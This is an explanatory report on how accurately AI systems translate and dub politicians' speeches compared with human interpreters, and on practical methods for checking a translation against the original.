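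The scores also don't show that the AI and human interpreters tended to make different kinds of errors. On the second half of Sunak's speech, the best system made four major errors of meaning and one major omission, and it left out no minor details. The eight best interpreters averaged 1.2 major errors of meaning and 1.5 major omissions, and each left out about ten minor details. The eight weakest averaged nine major omissions. Ding points out that an omission leaves listeners with less information, while a distortion leaves them with false information and no sign that it is false. Distortion is usually worse when translating politicians because the false version can be quoted.

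Many of the machines' errors would be obvious to a person. When Amodei said of AI progress that "that march has just been constant", four of the five systems translated "march" as the month. When he thanked his host for having him and the host replied "Not at all", one system merged the two remarks into thanks for *not* having him attend in person. None of the systems tracked who was speaking. In Sunak's speech, four of the best system's five major errors began with a misrecognised word or a misplaced sentence break. "Raw computing power" became "real computing power" in one transcript and "rule computing power" in another. An office that has the script could catch nearly all of these errors by correcting the transcript before translation.

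Ding had only one recording of each type, so she can't separate the effect of a script from that of the speaker, the pace or the presence of an interviewer. The interview was faster, at about 170 words a minute against 140. Both men are native speakers with standard accents, so the results fairly represent how the machines perform under favorable conditions. Ding judged the machines' on-screen text, so she didn't measure anything that a synthetic voice might add.

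### Why human error rates vary so much

*Simultaneous Interpreting and AI Text-Mediated Output* (Ioannidis, 2026) compares the European Parliament's official Greek interpretation of three English speeches with a translation of an uncorrected automatic transcript by the program DeepL. The speeches came from the plenary of 24 November 2025 and lasted about 17 minutes in all. The interpretation had 49 errors, 31 of them omissions, and the machine translation had 28 errors and no omissions. But major errors were about equally common, with four in the interpretation and three in the machine translation, or 1.9 and 1.4 per 1,000 words.

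DeepL had an advantage over interpreters because it worked from a finished transcript of the whole speech. Ioannidis describes this as a best case for the translation step of a cascade. Dubbing a recording is similar, so his result may be a better guide to dubbed videos than to live translation. He marked all the errors himself, without a second judge.

The human error rate depends heavily on who is counting. Ioannidis's professional interpreters made 22.8 errors per 1,000 words. *Experimenting with Machine Interpreting in the PL-EN Language Pair* (Korybski, Figiel and colleagues, 2026) reports that two EU-accredited interpreters made 11 errors in 2,073 words, or about 5 per 1,000, in a June 2025 experiment at the University of Warsaw. This fourfold gap between professionals of similar standing probably reflects the counting rules and the density of the speeches more than the interpreters'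 ability. In the Warsaw experiment, the professionals, students and AI systems all interpreted the same event (a popular lecture on Japanese history, with an introduction and questions in Polish) under the same counting rules. Final-year interpreting students made 27 errors, and the two commercial AI systems made 53 and 51.

The AI systems in Warsaw also made errors that a listener could hardly have made sense of. The speaker recounted how a Japanese woman kills herself after an American couple take away her child. One system said that "they receive the Japanese" and then that "he commits suicide". The other began a sentence by reading out a punctuation mark, "Dot", which the politician would have appeared to say if the system had used a cloned voice.

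Court interpreting has similar stakes to official speech, since somebody will hold the speaker to the words. Braun and Singureanu (2026), in *AI, technology and the spoken word*, staged mock trials in English and Romanian and scored an AI interpreter on a scale that deducts more for serious errors. It reached 93.6% accuracy when interpreting simultaneously from English, and 91.1% and 87.6% when it waited for each speaker to finish. They compared this with 97.9% to 98.2% for professional conference interpreters in an earlier study of fast, dense speech. Even at its best, the AI made roughly six weighted errors per 100 words, against two for the professionals. It translated the instruction that a defendant is innocent until "the evidence satisfies you" into Romanian as until the evidence *pleases* you, and it gave no output for the question "Where had you been earlier that day?"

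Claims that machines interpret as well as people often rest on unequal comparisons. Ding discusses a 2024 paper that reported human parity for an English–Chinese system, but the paper took its threshold for human performance from earlier literature instead of having interpreters work on the same speeches. She also cites a 2026 comparison of four systems with professional interpreters in five languages, in which the machines covered more of the source than the interpreters did. The researchers warned that their measure can count an interpreter's skilled compression as a loss.

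The comparison is also biased in favor of human interpreters, because Ioannidis treated an interpreter's embellishments as strategy rather than errors. When Tineke Strik, the rapporteur on Hungary, thanked a commissioner for being there, in the official Greek interpretation she thanked the Commission for being there "at least". Ioannidis thinks this captures an irony in the original, and he may be right. But it states outright a jab that she had only implied, which is an addition under a strict definition of fidelity. A fairer count would probably narrow the human advantage on tone but leave the advantage on meaning.

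### The World Health Assembly test

The worst results come from the material closest to everyday diplomacy. For the *Report on WORDLY AI Interpretation* (2025), the World Health Organization's interpreters had the commercial service Wordly interpret 18 speeches from the 2024 World Health Assembly, three in each of WHO's six official languages, into the other five. Staff interpreters and translators, helped by two people who had taught interpreting at the University of Geneva, graded every sentence or two as good, poor or unacceptable.

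The 90 interpretations averaged 46%, against a pass mark of 75%. Only one passed, the interpretation of an Australian speech from English into French, with 83%. The lowest score was 5%, for a speech by the Democratic Republic of the Congo interpreted from French into Arabic. The graders also counted "reputational risks", meaning errors that could make a speaker look ridiculous, offend a country or cause a diplomatic incident. They found 228. Every interpretation had at least one, and under WHO's rules, one was enough to disqualify it.

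Names and numbers caused much of the trouble. Haiti became "Heidy" and Greece became "Chris". When Spain's delegate referred to terrorist attacks by Hamas, the Arabic audio replaced "Hamas" with a meaningless word, and the system's transcript replaced it with the US. A speech described cutting maternal mortality "by about 70%", but the French and Russian versions said "to about 70%". If 100 women had been dying, the original would mean 30 deaths remained, and the translation would mean 70. Hepatitis became Ebola in one speech. In another, the Bangladeshi slogan "Joy Bangla" became the name of the person chairing the meeting, and the translation also got that person's sex wrong.

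Part of the gap between this and Ding's result comes from the speeches. WHO's team chose difficult ones, with regional accents, acronyms, cultural references and delivery of up to 185 words a minute, whereas Sunak spoke standard English at a comfortable pace. Wordly was also an earlier system than those Ding tested. The graders belonged to the profession the product might replace, and they had no human interpretation to grade on the same scale, though a strict examiner might have failed some of the human versions too.

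The errors themselves are harder to dismiss, because using "to" in place of "by" is wrong whoever notices it. The team says another international organisation tested a rival product, KUDO, and reached very similar conclusions. Most of the world's ministers also sound more like the speakers at the Assembly than like Sunak. The test probably understates how well the best systems of late 2026 handle a clean recording, but it is still a reasonable warning about accented speakers, crowded agendas and languages other than English.

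### Words that nobody said

Some errors begin before translation, because speech recognisers sometimes transcribe sentences that are not in the audio. When a cascaded system translates and voices such a sentence, it produces an unintended fabrication.

The best-known evidence concerns Whisper, OpenAI's widely used speech recogniser. In 2024 Allison Koenecke and colleagues used it to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection centred on people with the language disorder aphasia. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) reports that about 1% of the transcripts contained whole invented phrases or sentences, and that 38% of those inventions were harmful, such as by describing violence or implying a false authority. Invention was more common in recordings with long pauses. Politicians speaking from a script pause less than people with aphasia, so the rate for official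 speeches is probably lower. Whisper's mistakes also spread to other recognisers, because developers have trained some of them on its transcripts.

Speech recognisers do worst when nobody is speaking, and recordings of official events have plenty of such stretches, including applause, music and walks to the podium. In a 2025 test described in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), Whisper's large-v3 version wrote text for 40.3% of clips without speech, often thank-yous, subtitle-style phrases or markers for applause. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, measured a rate of 86.9% for the same version on different clips. They cut it to 27.3% by adjusting the model's internal signals, which slightly reduced accuracy on real speech.

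Newer speech recognisers still produce text from recordings that contain no speech. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each did so for 25.2% of noise-only files, and FunASR did so for 29.3%. The rate was 4.5% for the paper's own model, which was trained to detect when a signal was too uncertain to transcribe. The test sets differ too much to show that the newer recognisers beat Whisper, but the 4.5% rate suggests that the problem is largely fixable.

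A dubbing system that first separates the voice from the background should avoid some of these inventions, though none of these papers tested that. An invented "thank you" over applause does little harm, but an invented sentence in the middle of a real passage is dangerous because it would sound like part of the speech.

### Tone, emphasis and political slant

AI voice translation loses more of a speaker's attitude than of the content. *The Interspeech 2026 Challenge on Transfer of Pragmatic Intent in Speech-to-Speech Translation* (Ward, de Korte and colleagues, 2026) measured how well systems carry over what a speaker is trying to do with an utterance, beyond its literal meaning. The best system scored 1.2 points below human performance on a five-point scale. The challenge focused on conversations across languages, so results for podium speeches might be better or worse.

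Ioannidis found this loss in Parliament, where DeepL made 11 errors of tone and appropriateness and the interpreters, by his rules, made none. Strik spoke of a "dizzying array" of new violations in Hungary, but the Greek translation mentioned only "a series" of them. She said the Commission "failed to take" decisive action, and the machine translated this as "did not take", which is less critical. It also turned the rule of law into good governance and, because of a misrecognised abbreviation, the EU's Court of Justice into a "General Audit Office". In a speech on migrant smuggling, it sometimes used a Greek word for smuggling goods rather than people.

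Translation systems that soften criticism might also lean politically, for instance by toning down attacks on some governments more than on others, either because of their training data or because a developer wanted them to. None of the studies here tests for this. A proper test would put the same sentence through a system many times, changing only the government or party named, and compare the verbs and hedges in the translations.

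The Greek examples are weak evidence against political slant. The machine translation toned down Strik's attack on Hungary's government and the Commission, but it also toned down a rebuttal by Dubravka Šuica, a member of the Commission, of a rumour that the Erasmus exchange programme promotes migration. This looks more like a general tendency towards neutral phrasing, though three speeches are too few to settle the question. Such a tendency would still have political effects, because it does more for a politician whose original words were extreme.

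### Some languages fare worse

WHO's results varied by language, though less than one might expect. Interpretation into English averaged 51%, into French 50% and into Chinese 40%. Speeches originally in English scored highest, at 54%, and those in French lowest, at 36%. The French result probably reflects the particular speeches, because the set included a very fast one from Senegal by a nervous speaker. Three speeches per language are too few to separate the effect of the language from that of the speaker. The weak Hindi and Korean results in Koudounas and colleagues' much larger benchmark are better evidence of a real gap between languages.

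Listeners are a poor source of information about these gaps. The UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, tried AI interpretation from Wordly and Interprefy at informal meetings between 2023 and 2024. Delegates found the quality acceptable for general information in most languages except Arabic, but WHO's interpreters gave one of these two suppliers a failing grade in every language. The occasions were different and the ITU had no formal scoring method. A simpler explanation is a general weakness of user surveys that Braun and Singureanu describe. People who don't understand the original can't detect the errors, so they may judge by how fluent the translation sounds.

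### What the studies leave unmeasured

The large annual machine translation contests don't fill the gaps. The speech translation contest IWSLT ranks systems mainly by automatic scores for how closely their output resembles a reference translation, with some human evaluation added, according to its *Offline ST track*. *Streaming Translation and Transcription Through Speech-to-Text Causal Alignment* (2026) compares its own system with eight entries from the 2026 contest and with commercial live translators from Google, OpenAI and Gradium. It uses only automatic scores, and none of its five test sets is a collection of official speeches. Automatic scores can show which system is better, but not how many of a minister's commitments were mistranslated.

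The WMT contest for text translation has a speech category, in which systems can work from an automatic transcript. *North Small Translate* (2026), from the AI company Cohere, describes a sensible way to grade it. Another AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, compared each translation with a transcript that people had cleaned up, so it could penalise errors that began in speech recognition. Cohere's researchers used an AI grader because they had found that the older automatic scores no longer track human judgement well. However, each category has only about 180 segments, and a general grade for adequacy doesn't distinguish a lost negation from a lost adjective.

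The researchers in these studies did not count errors in hedges, negations or deadlines separately, although those errors would matter most in the minister's sentence. Ding comes closest, with separate codes for minor errors in numbers and terminology. None of the researchers asked listeners who heard an error what they believed the speaker had promised. The closest thing to a test of cloned voices on political material is still the set of short European Parliament clips in Koudounas and colleagues' benchmark. The comparisons with interpreters do not include the dubbing products that offices and private uploaders use, such as YouTube's and HeyGen's.

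The samples are also small. The speeches from Sunak, the European Parliament and the World Health Assembly together last less than an hour and a half. A system that reversed a government's position once in every hundred speeches, a rate a foreign ministry would find intolerable, could easily pass all three tests without making that error. The figures also apply only to the systems available at the time. The Warsaw systems are from mid-2025 and Ding's are from February 2026, before Google's two newest live translation models, so the current error rate for prepared speech is probably lower than hers.

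Finally, no one has compared raw machine translations with ones that a competent person has checked before release. Someone who knew both languages would have caught most of the errors above, including "Heidy" and the month of March, in a single reading. For a recorded speech, the error rate that matters most to an office is the rate after such a check, which is unknown.

### When a platform announced a chief minister's death

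AI has mistranslated officials outside tests, and the clearest recent case involved text rather than speech. On 15 July 2025, Siddaramaiah, the chief minister of the Indian state of Karnataka, posted on Instagram in Kannada that he was paying his respects to the late actress B. Saroja Devi. Meta's automatic English translation began "Chief Minister Siddaramaiah passed away", according to Orie's *Meta apologizes after auto-translation mistakenly announces Indian state chief minister's death*. Under MQM, this is one accuracy error in one sentence, and it is hard to grade as anything but critical.

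Siddaramaiah's media adviser wrote to Meta the next day. Siddaramaiah himself called faulty translation "especially dangerous when it comes to official communication" and warned citizens that translations on Meta's platforms are often inaccurate (The Week, *Faulty auto-translation of Kannada on Meta platforms distorting facts CM Siddaramaiah*, 2025). On 17 July Meta apologised and said it had fixed an issue that "briefly caused this inaccurate Kannada translation" (The Week, *Meta apologises for inaccurate Kannada translation claims to have fixed issue*, 2025).

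The chief minister's office had not requested the translation and had no chance to read it first. Because the translation was text, anyone who could read Kannada could compare it with the original on the same screen, and the error was absurd enough for people to notice it quickly. If a cascade's translation step had made the same error, listeners would have heard Siddaramaiah announce his own death in his own voice. A less absurd error, such as a wrong date, might have gone unnoticed.

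The correction was also incomplete. When CNN (2025) checked the post again on the Friday after the apology, the English translation now said that the dead actress was paying "his last respects".

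## How can a translation be checked against the original?

A bilingual person with both recordings and enough time can catch nearly every error that matters. Few newsrooms or ministries have such a person free for every language, so the practical problem is deciding which sentences that person should hear. A full check runs in this order:

1. Find the complete original speech.
2. Transcribe the original and the translation independently.
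3. Align the two transcripts segment by segment.
4. Compare the meaning of each pair of segments.
5. List whatever appears in one version and not in the other.
6. Have a bilingual person judge the flagged segments while listening to both recordings.

Software can do much of steps 2 to 5, but each automatic method tends to miss particular kinds of error.

### Finding the complete original

The search for the original comes first because every later step compares the translation with it. Translating the dub back into the politician's language can't replace the original, because a translation program can turn even an invented speech into fluent text that looks like a transcript.

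The original also has to be complete. If a clip stops before the minister says "if the ceasefire holds until 15 March", even an accurate translation of the clip presents a conditional offer as unconditional.

Names, numbers and dates usually stay the same in translation, so they are the best search terms for finding the original, along with the venue and day of the speech. Parliaments, foreign ministries and presidents' offices publish transcripts, which are much faster to search than video. The European Parliament publishes its debates in the language each member spoke, and the UN's video archive usually offers the original audio alongside the interpreters' channels. If the dub has a signed link to its source, no search is needed.

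A transcript helps to find the recording but shouldn't replace it. Governments often release speeches in advance, marked "check against delivery" because the speaker may depart from the script, as Milei did in Davos. Hansard, the official report of the British Parliament, leaves out repetitions and corrects obvious mistakes, so it can differ from an accurate dub of the same speech.

### Transcribing and aligning

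The dubbing tool's own transcript is a poor reference for checking its translation. If the tool misheard a phrase, as with Sunak's "raw computing power", its translation will match its transcript, so comparing the two won't reveal the error. A different speech recogniser may not make the same mistake. Running two recognisers shows where their transcripts disagree, and a person should listen to the original recording at those points.

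The translated audio also needs a fresh transcript, even when the publisher supplies the translated text, because the voice generator can misread an abbreviation or a number. *STEB* (2026), a benchmark for expressive speech translation, has a scale for grading transcripts, on which a 5 matches the audio perfectly and a 4 has one or two small errors that don't affect comprehension. The transcript of a sentence that people are quoting needs to score a 5.

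Checking tools often don't count speech recognition mistakes as translation errors. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), which scored translations of material that included transcribed speech, separates "transcription artifacts" from translation errors. This is fair when grading a translator who worked from a bad transcript. But in a dub that clones a politician's voice, the audience hears the recognition mistakes in that voice, so a check has to count them as errors.

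Alignment then pairs each segment of the original with its translation. A segment without a partner is a likely omission or addition. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in the 2025 contest for translation checkers that gives any unpaired sentence 25 points, the worst score on its scale, and then averages the scores of all the sentences. The average can still hide a missing sentence. If 99 sentences of a 100-sentence speech score 1 and the other is missing from the translation, the average is 1.24, so the list of unpaired sentences is more useful than the score.

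Some alignment tools can't produce that list. IWSLT uses software to cut each system's output into pieces that fit the reference translation before scoring it. That works for ranking systems, but it can make a missing sentence look like two or three poor matches.

### Back-translation and the errors it hides

Back-translation puts the translated speech back into the original language, so that someone who reads only that language can compare it with the original. It has been used as a check since at least 1970, according to *M-GATE* (2026). It suits a minister's staff checking an Arabic translation, since they know exactly what she said but may not know Arabic.

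Back-translation misses an error when translating back into the original language reverses it. Early research cited by *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a paper on checking multilingual manuals, found that the idiom "tit for tat" could be recovered perfectly from a bad translation. A system that translates word for word produces nonsense in the other language, and another word-for-word system turns the nonsense back into the idiom. The same problem would arise with the "march" of AI progress, which Ding's systems mistook for the month. In a written English back-translation, the only sign of the mistake would be the capital letter in "March", and in a spoken one there would be no sign.

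Translating a translation back into the original language can hide errors, even with better systems, because a strong system can infer what a garbled sentence must have meant and repair it. Using a different company's system for the back-translation makes it less likely that both systems will make the same mistake.

Back-translation also raises false alarms. *IndicDBBench* (2026) found that round-trip scores mostly reflected how predictable a text was, and that human translators lost points for different but correct wording. A vivid passage may come back changed even if it was translated well, while a line thanking the hosts will come back intact.

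Back-translation has had mixed results in experiments with users. In a study of 52 people that *INVAR-Agri* cites, it made users more confident without improving their translations. In another study, physicians caught a critical error in a risky medication instruction more often with back-translation than with an automatic quality score. Back-translation probably works best for readers looking for a specific dangerous mistake and may merely reassure other readers.

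That reader needs a scale that puts meaning ahead of style. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) grades mostly correct text with critical mistranslations as "unreliable", lower than awkward, overly literal text that roughly keeps the meaning. An office should likewise correct errors of meaning before awkward phrasing.

### Scores that need no human translation

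Quality estimation gives a translation a score from the source and the output alone. CometKiwi, a widely used text version, turns the source sentence and its translation into two long lists of numbers, s and h, which represent their meanings. A small neural network receives s, h, the differences between them and their products, and returns a score. BLASER 2.0 does something similar with audio, so it needs no transcript. The simplest way to compare two such lists is cosine similarity:

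similarity = (s · h) ÷ (|s| × |h|)

The result is 1 when the lists point the same way and about 0 when they have nothing in common.

Researchers test these scores by checking whether they rank translations as people do. A common measure is Kendall's tau. To compute it, researchers take the number of pairs of translations that the score ranks as people did, subtract the number it ranks the other way, and divide the result by the total number of pairs. Guessing gives a tau of about 0. *HydraQE* (Krahn and Fosler-Lussier, 2026) reports the results below for English speech translated into German and Chinese. The last column converts tau into the share of pairs that the score ranked as people did, ignoring ties.

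| Checker | Works from | Tau | Agrees with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLASER 2.0 | Audio | 0.19 | 60% |
| SpeechQE | Audio | 0.23 | 61% |
| CometKiwi | Human transcript | 0.29 | 64% |
| HydraQE | Audio | 0.29 | 65% |

Random guessing would agree 50% of the time. CometKiwi also had transcripts made by people, which someone checking a foreign speech rarely has. When Züfle, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation*, gave it automatic transcripts with about a quarter of the words wrong, its tau fell from 0.33 to 0.28 for German and from 0.36 to 0.29 for Chinese. BLASER 2.0 looks better in *S2SCORE* (2026), where its correlation with human ratings of adequacy was about 0.60, though the paper's own speech-only metric beat it. The results don't conflict, because they come from different measures and different data.

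The scores are much better at comparing whole systems. Koudounas and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between listeners' ratings of systems and a COMET score computed from automatic transcripts. Scores for audio quality and voice similarity predicted those ratings poorly, so an office choosing a dubbing supplier should ask for a COMET score rather than a voice-match percentage.

In the 2025 contest, Lavie and colleagues included a control metric that scores a translation without using the original. On individual segments, it agreed with human raters slightly more often than CometKiwi did (0.494 against 0.484). This suggests why single sentences are so hard to judge. Much of what these scores measure must be how good the translation looks by itself, which is of little use for catching a fluent sentence with the wrong date.

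The training data adds to the weakness. Krahn and Fosler-Lussier created bad examples by cutting 30% to 60% of the words or replacing 40% to 60%. They left out one-word changes because software can't determine whether such a change reverses the meaning or leaves it intact. The minister's "not" is one of 13 words, so changing it alone would be a smaller edit than any in those examples.

### Language models that mark errors

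A language model can mark the words that are wrong and rate how serious each error is. Unlike a score, these marks show the bilingual reviewer which words to check.

Researchers usually report F1, which combines precision (how much of what the model marked was really an error) with recall (how many of the errors it found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

In the 2025 contest, the three main entries scored 9% to 13% on average, and a second human annotator scored 47%. The contest counted individual characters, so a model lost points if it marked the right error but included an extra word. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) also used a measure that counted any overlap with a human's mark as a match. On that measure, two humans scored 0.51 against each other, and four models scored 0.39 to 0.44 against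 the humans.

The models did nearly as well as people on serious errors and on mistranslations, and worse on omissions. These F1 figures are for German and English translations of English and Chinese texts:

| Type of error | Two humans | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major errors | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Mistranslation | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Omission | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Addition | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

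Gemini 2.5 Flash was best at finding omissions. Much stronger models were on sale by late 2026, so the current figures are probably higher. Asking a model to quote the wrong words works better than asking for their position, and this will likely stay true for newer models. When Almaghout and colleagues asked for the position of each error, at least 80% of the positions did not match the words the model had quoted.

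### Asking both texts the same questions

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *AskQE*, designed a check for people who can't read the translation. A language model extracts simple facts from the original, and a second program discards any that the original doesn't support. The model then writes questions about the remaining facts and answers them twice, once from the original and once from a back-translation. The score is the average similarity of the paired answers:

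score = (D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₙ) ÷ n

Here D is the similarity of the two answers to one question, and n is the number of questions, usually three or four per sentence.

AskQE was tested on biomedical texts in which professional translators had marked the errors, with a simulated user who accepted or rejected each translation. The simulated user made the right choice 76% of the time with AskQE, 69% with a plain back-translation score, 64% with the quality estimator xCOMET and 60% with another, MetricX. AskQE's own scores averaged 0.69 for translations with critical errors and 0.74 for those with only neutral remarks, so a user learns more from seeing a question with two different answers than from the score.

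AskQE had trouble detecting changes of intensity, such as "small" becoming "very small". This is a serious weakness for diplomacy, where "concerned" and "deeply concerned" can express different policies. AskQE also relies on back-translation, so it can miss the same errors.

An entailment test checks whether anyone who accepts one sentence must also accept another. Ki and colleagues use one to filter facts, but running it in both directions can also check a translation directly. If the original entails the translation but the translation doesn't entail the original, the translation has probably left something out. If only the translation entails the original, it has added or strengthened something. Neither entails the other when they contradict each other.

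### The minister's sentence, method by method

The minister said "We do not rule out talks if the ceasefire holds until 15 March." Suppose a dub contains either one of the four faulty versions from the previous section or the faithful paraphrase "We may still hold talks, provided the ceasefire lasts to 15 March", and that the back-translation is perfect, the most favourable case.

The simplest comparison counts shared words:

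overlap = 2 × shared words ÷ (words in the original + words in the back-translation)

The version that drops "not" has 11 words, all of which appear in the 13-word original, so its overlap is 22 ÷ 24, or 0.92. The three questions for the question check are whether the government rules out talks, what condition it sets, and until what date the condition applies.

| Version in the dub | Word overlap | Three questions | Entailment both ways |
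|---|---|---|---|
| Loses "not" | 0.92 | Caught | Fails both ways |
| "We will hold talks" | 0.75 | Missed | Original doesn't support it |
| "direct talks" | 0.96 | Missed | Original doesn't support it |
| "until 5 March" | 0.92 | Caught | Original doesn't support it |
| Faithful paraphrase | 0.48 | Passes | Passes |

Word overlap ranks the versions backwards, giving the only acceptable one the lowest score. The questions miss the added word "direct" because they were all written from the original, which doesn't say what kind of talks. Writing a second set from the translation, with questions such as "What kind of talks?", fixes this. The first set also misses the promise to hold talks, because a government that will hold talks also doesn't rule them out. A fourth question, "Has the government committed itself to talks?", would catch it.

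The entailment test catches all four errors, though a person did the reasoning here and a program could make mistakes. The date error is the hardest to catch. The faulty translation requires the ceasefire to last only until 5 March instead of 15 March, which makes the offer easier to claim than the original does. A program has to compare the dates to notice this.

Nobody can work out a CometKiwi or BLASER score by hand. Krahn and Fosler-Lussier left one-word changes like these out of their synthetic training examples. A current language model given any of these pairs alone would very likely spot the difference. It is harder to do so throughout a 2,000-word speech without also flagging dozens of harmless paraphrases.

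### Separate checks for negations, numbers and omissions

Since general scores are weakest on the errors that matter most in official speech, it makes sense to check those errors separately.

Metrics often misjudge whether a translation has kept a "not", according to *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026). The paper instead used a language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, to label the main clause of each translation as affirmative or negated, and compared the label with the source. It counted unclear cases as failures, which is also the right rule for a speech. The translation models it tested were accurate overall at keeping sentences affirmative or negated, though slightly less so for negated ones. Checking only main clauses would miss a lost "not" inside a condition, such as "if they do not withdraw".

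A short program can extract every figure, date and percentage from both transcripts and list the mismatches, which would catch the 5 March error. It would not catch the World Health Assembly error that turned "by about 70%" into "to about 70%", because the figure is the same, so a person should also read the words around each number. None of the validation studies above reports a separate score for wrong numbers.

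Omissions are rare, so an average score can hide them. In one set of translations used in *Scaling Unsupervised Word Alignment to Documents via Structural Constraints* (2026), annotators had marked only 0.2% of the characters as omitted. That paper tests word alignment, which links each word to its counterpart and so reveals words that have none. General scores are a poor substitute for word alignment. *M2PO* (2025) describes a "Zone of Uncertainty" for translations that cover between 30% and 80% of the source, where partial errors are common.

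Job titles and tenses also need checking. *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* (2026) found that every metric could distinguish a real translation from shuffled words, but that the metrics were poor at detecting changed tenses and substituted titles. The paper studied ancient texts rather than press conferences, but tense matters in official speech too, since "we have halted shipments" and "we will halt shipments" mean different things.

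### Checking tone and emphasis

No automatic check of tone is reliable yet. Züfle and colleagues used almost 16,000 pairs of translations in which only one of the two fitted the way the speaker had said the sentence, for instance which word carried the stress. They counted how often a checker gave the better translation the higher score:

accuracy = pairs with the right translation ahead ÷ all pairs

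Text-based checkers got 50%, the same as guessing, because they never receive the audio. BLASER 2.0 does receive it and got 51%. SpeechQE got between 20% and 38%, depending on the language. A speech model with further training was the best at judging ordinary quality but got only 9% to 20% on this test, probably because it often gave both translations the same score, and ties counted as wrong.

People therefore have to listen. In one simple method, one listener marks the stressed words, pauses and signs of irony in the original. A second listener, who hasn't seen those marks, does the same for the dub, and they compare. If a minister stressed "yet" in "we have not decided yet" and the dub stresses "decided", the transcripts will match and only the listeners will notice the difference. Methods for human rating of tone are still being developed, and Ward and colleagues reported both strengths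 and weaknesses in the ones they used.

### Live speech

When a live system starts speaking within two seconds, a bilingual listener has no time to notice a mistake and stop it. At the rate Ding measured for prepared speech, the translation of a 15-minute address would contain around ten serious errors.

If the product allows it, the organiser can give the system the script, names and technical terms in advance. A bilingual monitor can listen to both channels and switch the audience back to the original audio if the translation goes badly wrong. A broadcaster can also delay the translated channel by about 30 seconds, as radio stations do with live callers. This leaves time to stop an invented sentence, but not to rewrite every clumsy one.

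Afterwards, the recording should go through the same six steps as any other. A useful correction gives the time, what the audience heard and what the speaker said. If the dub stays online, someone should replace the audio as well, because people will keep cutting clips from it.

### Languages with few checkers

Automatic checks work worst for the languages and dialects with the fewest bilingual reviewers. In the data that Almaghout and colleagues studied, about 60% of translations meant for Egyptian Arabic were in Modern Standard Arabic instead. Human annotators followed the instruction to score these zero, but language models given the same instruction scored them highly because the meaning was right. Lavie and colleagues found a similar gap in detecting translations that people had scored below 10 out of 100. For Serbian, a second human scored 86% at this task and the best model scored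 74%.

Human judgement is also less reliable in these languages. Agreement between annotators was very low for Maasai in Almaghout and colleagues' data. Even for Hindi and Thai, which are widely spoken, two rounds of human scores agreed no better than chance. Developers of checkers also face a shortage of people who speak these languages. In *Pterodactyl*, Garland and Berger (2026) built a Northern Sámi test set by damaging sentences at random, because neither of them speaks the language.

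Specialised tools are appearing, such as *SSA-COMET* (2025), a set of metrics for under-resourced African languages. Scores for such languages should still be interpreted carefully, because automatic metrics tend to favour literal translations, according to *Omnilingual MT* (2026), a paper on a translation system for 1,600 languages.

Asking a native speaker who has never seen the original is often a better option. Doctors who work through interpreters use teach-back, in which the patient explains the instruction in their own words. A checker can similarly play the dub to a Maasai speaker, ask what the minister promised and under what conditions, and compare the answer with the transcript. The listener doesn't need to know English if the checker speaks both languages. It is better to use two listeners, neither of whom should work for the minister.

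### What human review costs

Reviewers should ask whether anyone could hold the speaker to something in the translation that she didn't say. This narrow question is easier to answer than whether the translation is good, which invites arguments about style, and it is closer to what the audience needs. Even professionals disagree about which words in a translation are wrong. For a sentence in the headlines, a second reviewer should answer the same question without seeing the first reviewer's verdict.

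Software can reduce the work of checking by choosing which segments people review. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) ranked English translations of Pali scriptures by how much of the source was preserved when the English was translated back into Pali. Reviewing the top 20% caught 67% of the major errors, in a sample that the researchers had deliberately filled with risky passages. About three in four of the reviewed segments had no major error.

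Marking likely errors in advance also helps reviewers find more of them. In a 2025 experiment that Almaghout and colleagues cite, annotators with AI assistance marked 1.6 errors per segment instead of 0.5, and the budget fell by 24% because they skipped segments that the software judged error-free. Skipping segments is sensible for an archive of thousands of speeches, but I would not recommend it for one speech by a head of government, where it saves perhaps an hour.

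Scoring the translation of a 15-minute speech by machine would cost cents. Garland and Berger used 68 million input tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and 11 million output tokens to score the whole 2026 contest test set of several hundred thousand translated segments, which is a few hundred tokens per segment. The figures below for human checking are rough planning estimates for a speech of the same length, about 2,100 words.

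| Check | Time | Approximate cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic checks | Minutes | Under €1 | A list of suspect segments |
| Bilingual review of the whole speech | 2 to 3 hours | €100 to €200 | A corrected text |
| Sworn translation | 1 to 2 days | €400 to €500 | A text with a signed declaration |

The price of a sworn translation is based on what German courts pay, roughly €2 per 55-character line. A court or ministry authorises sworn translators, who declare that their translations are complete and correct. The declaration covers only the written text, so someone still has to compare the transcript with the recording and the dub with the translation. Britain and the United States have no general equivalent, and translators there usually sign a certificate of accuracy. An official translation from a ministry's or parliament's own language service may take longer, but it carries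 the institution's authority.

For most speeches, automatic checks followed by a full bilingual review are the best value. A sworn translation is worth the money when a court, a treaty body or a sanctions committee will rely on the translation.

### "Only the original is authentic"

Institutions often attach a notice to translations saying that only the original text or speech is authentic, meaning that it has authority when two versions differ. The European Parliament, for example, offers its interpretation as a help to communication and treats only the original speech, or a revised written translation of it, as authentic. A translation without that status can still be accurate.

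Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, when the parties have authenticated a treaty in several languages, each version has equal authority unless the treaty provides or the parties agree that one prevails. A translation into any other language counts as authentic only if the parties agree. Some bilateral treaties are therefore signed in both countries' languages and in English, and the English version prevails if they differ. Security Council resolutions usually have no such clause, which is one reason people could keep arguing about the English and French versions of the 1967 resolution.

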